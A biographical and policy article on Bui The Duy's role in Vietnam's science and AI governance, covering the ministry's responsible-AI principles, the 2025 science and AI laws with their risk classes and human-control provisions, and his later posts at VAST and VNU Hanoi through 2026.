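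People's Army Newspaper's *Vietnam looks to build reputable AI brands* also reports Duy's view that ethics and responsibility come into every stage of an AI system, from building the algorithm and collecting data to training and use. Developers therefore have to deal with them from the start. For example, a bank might train a program to approve loans using records from years when it rarely lent to farmers, and the program may learn to turn farmers down. An inspector who checks only the finished product might notice the pattern, but correcting it could mean collecting new data and training the program again. Duy added that the question was not simply academic or legal, and that it involved many ministries.

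On 11 June 2024 MOST issued a guide with nine principles for the research and development of responsible AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ministry of Science and Technology guide outlining principles*. The principles include safety, privacy, accountability and controllability. The provincial newspaper Báo Trà Vinh (2024) reports that the ministry drew on sources including recommendations from UNESCO, ASEAN and the G7. VietNamNet's *New AI guidelines in Vietnam prioritize user safety and privacy* describes the guide's recommendations as voluntary. Still, the guide took MOST into a field that the 2021 strategy had not assigned to it.

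Duy promoted this guidance at AI4VN on 23 August 2024, when he opened the main session to a full hall of 500. The theme that year was generative AI, according to *Pioneering Responsible AI together* (2024) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He stressed responsible AI and recommended that organisations and individuals consult the ministry's documents in their research. BAVUTEX's *Việt Nam tự chủ tận dụng lợi thế từ công nghệ AI* (2024), a provincial government site's copy of a VnExpress report, also reports that he hoped companies would find AI solutions they could put into practice and make contacts with international organisations. He wanted the festival to help make Vietnam a regional and world centre for AI, which was the strategy's aim.

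The law school's project ended with a workshop on 12 December 2024. In BAVUTEX's *Mở ra nhiều cơ hội mới về quản trị* (2024), Duy says he is proud that three aims that were vague a year earlier had become real. The project had produced principles that suited Vietnam and were ready for use, formed what he calls the country's first research group on the responsibility and impact of new technology, and begun to bring together Vietnamese experts who could join international research on these questions.

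The law school's draft was separate from MOST's guide, although the ministry had commented on the draft as a main partner. It had five core values, including putting people at the centre and respecting Vietnamese culture, and seven principles, including a mechanism for handling complaints and putting harm right. The researchers called the draft "soft law", a code of conduct they would update regularly. Participants supported this approach but thought even advisory principles needed some means of enforcement for anyone to judge their effect. They also warned that the privacy principle might overlap with a bill on personal data. Duy asked the researchers to keep testing the principles and to write instructions for particular fields.

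At this workshop Duy made his boldest claim about Vietnamese policy, that international organisations all recognised the country as a pioneer in AI governance, even though it might be far behind the world in technology. The claim is hard to accept as it stands. Vietnam's guidance on responsible AI was voluntary and six months old, and the law school's principles were still a draft. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, had entered into force that August. "Pioneer" might be fair among countries of similar income, but Duy did not limit his claim to them.

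These statements deal mostly with harm from the ordinary use of AI, such as leaked data or copied work. Duy did not discuss whether people might lose control of highly capable systems, or whether someone might use them to cause a catastrophe, though governments had taken up both questions at an international summit in Britain in November 2023. The principle of controllability comes closest, but it is the ministry's rather than his own remark. He had told the 2019 festival that AI had replaced much manual labour, but he said this to illustrate the technology's importance. He said more about the risk of Vietnam falling behind than about the risks of AI itself.

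### The case for amending the science law

Duy applied similar reasoning to research in general in an undated VietnamPlus interview, *Law amendments aim to promote development of science and technology*, given before a new law replaced the Law on Science and Technology in 2025. Vietnam had adopted the earlier law in 2000 and revised it in 2013. Duy said it had played an important role but needed amending because digital technology was growing rapidly. He wanted the new version to draw more money and people from business into research and development.

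He proposed incentives for companies, such as lower land rents, especially for small and medium-sized firms in their difficult early years. He also said the state should run programmes to connect businesses with universities and help companies adopt research results. He asked for more investment in university research, support for postgraduates, and centres of excellence that would link research closely with training. He spoke well of spin-offs, companies that grow out of university research, because they earned revenue for universities and brought results to market.

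Duy thought the first financial problem to solve was how to make the science law fit existing financial policies. For example, if the science law promised a young company cheaper land but the land rules did not provide for it, the local office would probably charge the full rent. He therefore wanted a comprehensive revision that brought all the rules on research and development into the science law.

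He also wanted to adjust the rules on procurement and bidding for technology projects, whether funded by the state or by companies. Ordinary bidding works best when the buyer can describe the product in advance and compare prices. A laboratory developing a new sensor may not know which parts it needs until the first design fails, and a new tender for each change could delay the work for months.

His last proposal was a faster way to acquire new technology. Besides studying core technologies at home, he said, Vietnam could buy research results and inventions abroad and transfer them to domestic companies to use and develop further.

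## The merged ministry, the AI law and the return to VNU Hanoi, 2025–2026

On 1 March 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed most of the Ministry of Information and Communications. Duy kept his title, but he now worked in a much larger ministry under a new minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, who had led the information ministry. On 17 February the Politburo had moved the science minister, Huynh Thanh Dat, to a party post in propaganda. The National Assembly approved the merger the next day and confirmed Hung as head of the merged ministry that afternoon. Hung was a telecommunications engineer who had run Viettel, a state-owned telecoms group, before he joined the government in 2018.

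The merged ministry combined MIC's responsibilities for telecoms, post, radio frequencies, the IT industry and digital transformation with MOST's for research, intellectual property, standards and nuclear safety. Oversight of the press and publishing went to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism. Under the 2021 AI strategy, MOST had been mainly responsible for promoting research and MIC for writing technical rules, and the merged ministry took on both.

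VietNamNet reported that the new ministry had 26 departments, down 38.1% from the two old ministries' combined total of 42. According to VnExpress, the government's decree of 2 March set up only 25 (22 administrative bodies and three public service units), a cut of 40.5% from the same total. The decree is the better authority because it fixed the ministry's structure. VnExpress is one of the three service units, so it is part of the ministry it reports on.

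### Duy's place among the deputies

Each of the old ministries had three deputy ministers, and the merged one started with five. Duy, Le Xuan Dinh and Hoang Minh stayed on from MOST, while Pham Duc Long and Bui Hoang Phuong came from MIC. According to Vũ, Long had chaired the telecoms group VNPT and held a doctorate in electronics and telecommunications from Tokyo, and Phuong had studied information technology at VNU Hanoi and in Britain.

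It is unclear whether AI was among Duy's assigned fields. Neither VietNamNet's report on the 1 March ceremony nor the official notice, *Two deputy ministers appointed to Ministry of Science and Technology* (2025), gives the five deputies' fields. The deputies' public appearances do not settle the question, because several of them spoke about AI. On 26 September 2025, Phuong told the main session of AI4VN that the ministry expected to submit an AI law by the end of the year, as Truong (2025) reports in *The Ministry of Science and Technology continues to complete the legal framework*. Duy had opened the festival's main session a year earlier. The change might reflect a new division of work or just who was available that day.

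According to *Assoc. Prof. Dr. Bui The Duy appointed as Vice President* (Doan, 2026), the ministry's party organisation held its first congress on 16 August 2025, and Duy joined its executive committee and the smaller standing committee for 2025–2030.

On 3 September the Prime Minister appointed Vu Hai Quan permanent deputy minister, the deputy who ranks first and stands in for the minister. Quan had been President of Vietnam National University Ho Chi Minh City, VNU Hanoi's southern counterpart, and was a full member of the Central Committee. At the ceremony Hung called him highly qualified in AI, according to VJST's *Ministry of Science and Technology announces Prime Minister's Decision on appointment* (2025). The appointment placed Quan above Duy, who had seven years' experience as a deputy minister.

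### The science and innovation law

The National Assembly passed the *Law on Science, Technology and Innovation 2025, No. 93/2025/QH15* on 27 June 2025. Of 438 deputies, 435 supported it, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Creating breakthrough in science, technology, innovation development* (2025). The law has 73 articles. It took effect on 1 October, according to *Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ*, a list of laws from Vietnam's Ministry of Justice.

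Duy had argued that other rules could block the benefits promised in a science law. Article 4 of the new law partly deals with this problem. If the new law differs from another law "concerning science, technology and innovation", the new law applies unless the other one offers better terms. But a law on land or public spending may not count as one concerning science, so a promise of cheaper land could still fail.

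Article 9 allows for failure in research. For example, a laboratory that spends a state grant on a new sensor that never works does not have to return the money if it followed the procedures, took the required precautions against risk and spent the grant on its intended purpose. The officials who approved the project have similar protection from administrative and civil liability. Without it, they would have good reason to fund only projects that are almost certain to succeed, which tend to be the least original.

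Article 5 directs the state to judge research mainly by its results and leave the methods to researchers. Research in AI, as in medicine and biotechnology, must also ensure that people always supervise and control how the technology is developed and applied.

Some of these provisions fit what Duy had asked for in his VietnamPlus interview, but that isn't evidence that he wrote them. When VietnamPlus covered the law taking effect, Le Xuan Dinh explained it for the ministry.

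### How the AI law works

The National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It has 35 articles and replaced the AI chapter of an earlier 2025 law on the digital technology industry. It does not cover AI used exclusively for defence, security or ciphers.

The company or organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name is the "provider", and one that uses the system in its work is the "deployer". Before a system goes into service, its provider must place it in one of three classes:

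| Risk | Which systems | Before use | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Those that could do significant damage to life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Notify MOST and complete a conformity assessment | Periodic inspections, and others on signs of a violation |
| Medium | Those that could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | Notify MOST | Reports, sample tests or independent assessments |
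| Low | All others | No notice required | Inspections after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires them |

A program that looks for tumours in X-rays would probably be high-risk. A shop's chatbot that customers could mistake for a person would be medium-risk, and a spam filter low-risk. These examples are only illustrative, since the law leaves the detailed criteria to the government. Providers classify their own systems, so the scheme depends on their honesty and on the ministry's ability to catch mistakes. If inspectors find a false declaration, the authorities can demand a new classification or suspend the system.

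The conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. The Prime Minister draws up a list of systems that need a certificate from a registered or recognised assessment body. For other high-risk systems, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire such a body. The provider must manage risks and the quality of training data, keep technical documents and operating logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. The provider must also explain to the authorities in general terms how the system works, but does not have to hand over source code or trade secrets to do so.

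The main duty for medium-risk systems is transparency. Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images and video their systems generate, and deployers must label imitations of real people or events. Those responsible for low-risk systems have few duties beyond explaining the systems to the authorities when there are signs of a violation or of harm to someone's rights.

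After a serious incident, the law also requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. If a hospital uses the X-ray program correctly and a patient still suffers harm, the hospital must normally compensate the patient. It can recover the money from the program's maker if they have agreed to this. Patients therefore know whom to claim from, but a small hospital that signs a supplier's standard contract could bear the whole cost of the supplier's error.

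Article 4 calls for people to remain able to control and intervene in all decisions and behaviour of AI systems, and Article 7 forbids disabling the mechanisms for doing so. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the law has no separate safety duties for the makers of powerful general-purpose models. It mentions such models mainly as something the state should help to develop. Hung told VietNamNet that this was deliberate, and that the law governs applications, behaviour and risks because models change too quickly. The weakness of that approach is that a dangerous ability may come from the model itself and appear in every product built on it.

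The law made MOST the country's lead agency for AI. It also made the minister responsible for issuing a national ethics framework, which organisations are encouraged but not generally required to apply.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), AI systems already operating on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are used in health, education or finance. A bank that was already using AI to approve loans therefore has 18 months, although the authorities can suspend the system sooner if it risks causing serious damage.

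### What Duy said about AI in December 2025

Duy made his main public statement on the law on 2 December 2025, eight days before the vote. He was opening a talk in Hanoi on AI ethics and safety, one of the events around the VinFuture science prize. He said Vietnam would announce an AI law and a new AI strategy by the end of the year, according to VJST's *Vietnam shapes a new AI vision* (2025). The law passed on time, but the government did not approve the strategy until 2026.

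He described AI as changing from a tool into infrastructure, like electricity or the internet. He said countries that mastered their data, models and computing capacity would have an advantage in the economy and defence. Vietnam, he said, was building a national AI supercomputing centre; he had complained earlier about the lack of such a facility.

His explanation for the shortage of AI firms had also developed since 2019. He now stressed demand, arguing that AI businesses cannot grow without a market and that there is no market without applications. The state would therefore use more AI itself, and the National Technology Innovation Fund would spend up to 30–40% of its resources on support for small and medium-sized companies, partly through AI vouchers. A furniture maker, for example, could use a voucher to buy a Vietnamese program for planning deliveries, which would help both companies.

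Duy called for open standards, open data and open source code, but wanted important applications to run on Vietnamese infrastructure. Open models can serve both aims. A hospital could download one from abroad and run it on a server in Hanoi, keeping patients' records in the country. It could not do that with a foreign model available only through its maker's servers. The law contains a similar infrastructure rule for important applications in essential sectors, and the Prime Minister decides which ones it covers.

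On safety, Duy summed up the policy as "Fast – Safe – Humane" and said that people must always make the final decision. He named ethics, employment and public trust as challenges and promised a code of AI ethics. Keeping final decisions with people is hard in practice. An official who has to approve 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each and may end up accepting them all. The accounts of the talk include no proposal from Duy for preventing this.

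He ended with three proposals, which Hải Danh (2025) reports in *Vietnam shaping AI strategy towards humanity and safety*. He said Vietnam should train people at every level, from basic knowledge to expert skills. He said engineers, doctors, teachers and policymakers should all help design and monitor AI systems. His third proposal was that the country should learn from advanced systems of governance abroad and speak up in international forums.

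Much of the speech was the ministry's common position. Hung also said that AI should develop quickly, safely and humanely, according to Hanoi Times. Discussing the AI law with VietNamNet, he predicted that every citizen could have an AI assistant of a kind once reserved for senior officials. VietNamNet reported that Duy made the same comparison shortly before the law passed, at an event that was probably the VinFuture talk. Hung had announced the plans for the law and the updated strategy on 15 September, as VGP reported in *Viet Nam to enact AI law in 2025* (2025). The speech is therefore better evidence of the policy Duy presented than of what he contributed to it.

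### Eleven weeks at VAST

Duy left the ministry a month after the AI law passed. Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh appointed him a vice president of VAST by Decision 72/QD-TTg, effective 11 January 2026. He served under VAST's president, Chau Van Minh, alongside the standing vice president, Tran Hong Thai, and three other vice presidents.

His term at VAST was supposed to last five years, but he left after eleven weeks. Doan's report does not explain the transfer or describe his duties there.

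### President of VNU Hanoi

Chinh appointed Duy President of VNU Hanoi on 31 March 2026, by Decision 529/QD-TTg. The post was open because Hoang Minh Son had become acting Minister of Education and Training more than a month earlier, according to Việt Nam News' *PM appoints new president* (2026).

According to VNU, Chinh described Duy at the ceremony as a young, experienced manager and scientist who understood education, technology and innovation. That explains why the government thought Duy suitable, but not why he moved so soon after starting a five-year term at VAST.

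Chinh set VNU Hanoi a target of reaching the world's top 500 universities by 2030. The reports do not name a ranking, and the main ones measure different things. A ranking based largely on surveys of academics reflects reputation, which changes slowly, while one based on publications can respond faster to new research money. Chinh also wanted quicker work on the Hoa Lac campus, which is meant to combine teaching, research, technology transfer and a "smart" university town, and he asked for a plan for the site with a 100-year vision. Duy pledged to devote his full capacity and experience to the job.

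His first recorded decisions were appointments. On 10 April he appointed Nguyen Hoang Oanh, then a vice rector, as rector of Vietnam Japan University, another member of VNU Hanoi. On 25 May he handed over decisions appointing the heads of seven member universities to five-year terms from 1 June, according to Tường Vân's *Vietnam National University, Hanoi appoints principals of member schools* (2026).

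The May appointments mostly kept existing leaders in place. Le Thanh Son stayed at the University of Science, Hoang Anh Tuan at the University of Social Sciences and Humanities, Nguyen Truc Le at the University of Economics and Business, and Chu Duc Trinh at UET, where Duy had taught. Do Tuan Minh was to lead the languages university and Tran Thanh Nam the University of Education. Nguyen Tien Vinh became rector of the University of Law, whose earlier work on AI principles Duy had supported from the ministry.

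In September, provincial governments recruited two of Duy's vice presidents. Dao Thanh Truong was elected a vice chairman of the Bac Ninh People's Committee, as Nguyễn (2026) reports in *Phó giám đốc ĐH Quốc gia Hà Nội làm Phó chủ tịch*. On the same day, 24 September, Tuổi Trẻ's *Phó giám đốc ĐHQGHN được giới thiệu để bầu giữ chức Phó* (2026) reported that Pham Bao Son, who had worked at VNU Hanoi for about 20 years, was a candidate for the same post in Hung Yen.

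### The 120-day plan

On 25 October 2026 Duy launched a "120-Day Breakthrough Development Plan" at Hoa Lac, with Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung present. The plan runs from the start of November to the end of February 2027. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam National University urged to lead in technology development* (2026) lists the plan's four areas as governance and campus infrastructure; science and innovation; cooperation with the state and business; and staff development and international academic relations. The published outline has no numerical targets, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in March whether the plan has succeeded.

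Dung praised the university for founding six companies based on its research. Duy had publicly supported such spin-offs as a deputy minister, but Dung did not say how many of the six were founded during Duy's presidency. Dung asked VNU Hanoi to reform its governance, attract talented people, take on major national research tasks and use AI more. He also wanted Hoa Lac to have room for 60,000 students by 2030.

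Dung also asked MOST, Duy's former ministry, to work with the Ministry of Finance on a way to fund research at the leading universities in packages. A laboratory with a single budget for a whole programme could move money from a failed experiment to one that was working without submitting a new application each time. Duy had complained about similarly rigid financial rules when he argued for changing the science law. As head of a university, he would now benefit from package funding, but others will decide whether to introduce it.

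### Teaching technology students in the age of AI

As President, Duy made his clearest statement on AI on 16 November 2026, at the 70th anniversary of the University of Science. According to VnExpress' *PGS. TS Bùi Thế Duy* (2026), he said that AI and automation could completely replace 90% of the work of students of information technology, electronics and telecommunications, and many other technology subjects. His former faculty trains people for such jobs, whereas at AI4VN in 2019 he had talked about AI replacing manual labour.

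VnExpress does not give a source for the 90% figure, which is best read as a warning. The figure also does not show what would happen to employment. If AI takes over 90% of a programmer's tasks, a company might dismiss most of its programmers or keep them and produce far more software.

Duy's answer was to teach more fundamentals. He said that universities around the world were returning to basic mathematics, and he wanted the University of Science to connect its training in basic science with strategic technologies. He said his specialist school and one year at university in Hanoi had given him the grounding in mathematics, physics and chemistry he needed to study information technology abroad. The argument for this approach is that graduates who understand probability can apply it to new programming tools, even though the ones they trained on may be obsolete within a few years. But it protects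 them from unemployment only if AI takes over mathematical work more slowly than programming, or if employers still need people who can check the results. VnExpress reports no argument from Duy on either point.

He also wanted the university to lead in using AI for basic research, to speed it up and publish more. He cited a South Korean COVID-19 test kit, which he said took a month to develop instead of the usual year because its developers simulated the chemical reactions using large databases. Without such tools, he said, Vietnamese researchers would be at a serious disadvantage to their colleagues abroad. He promised to help the university adopt them, though VnExpress mentions no budget or date.
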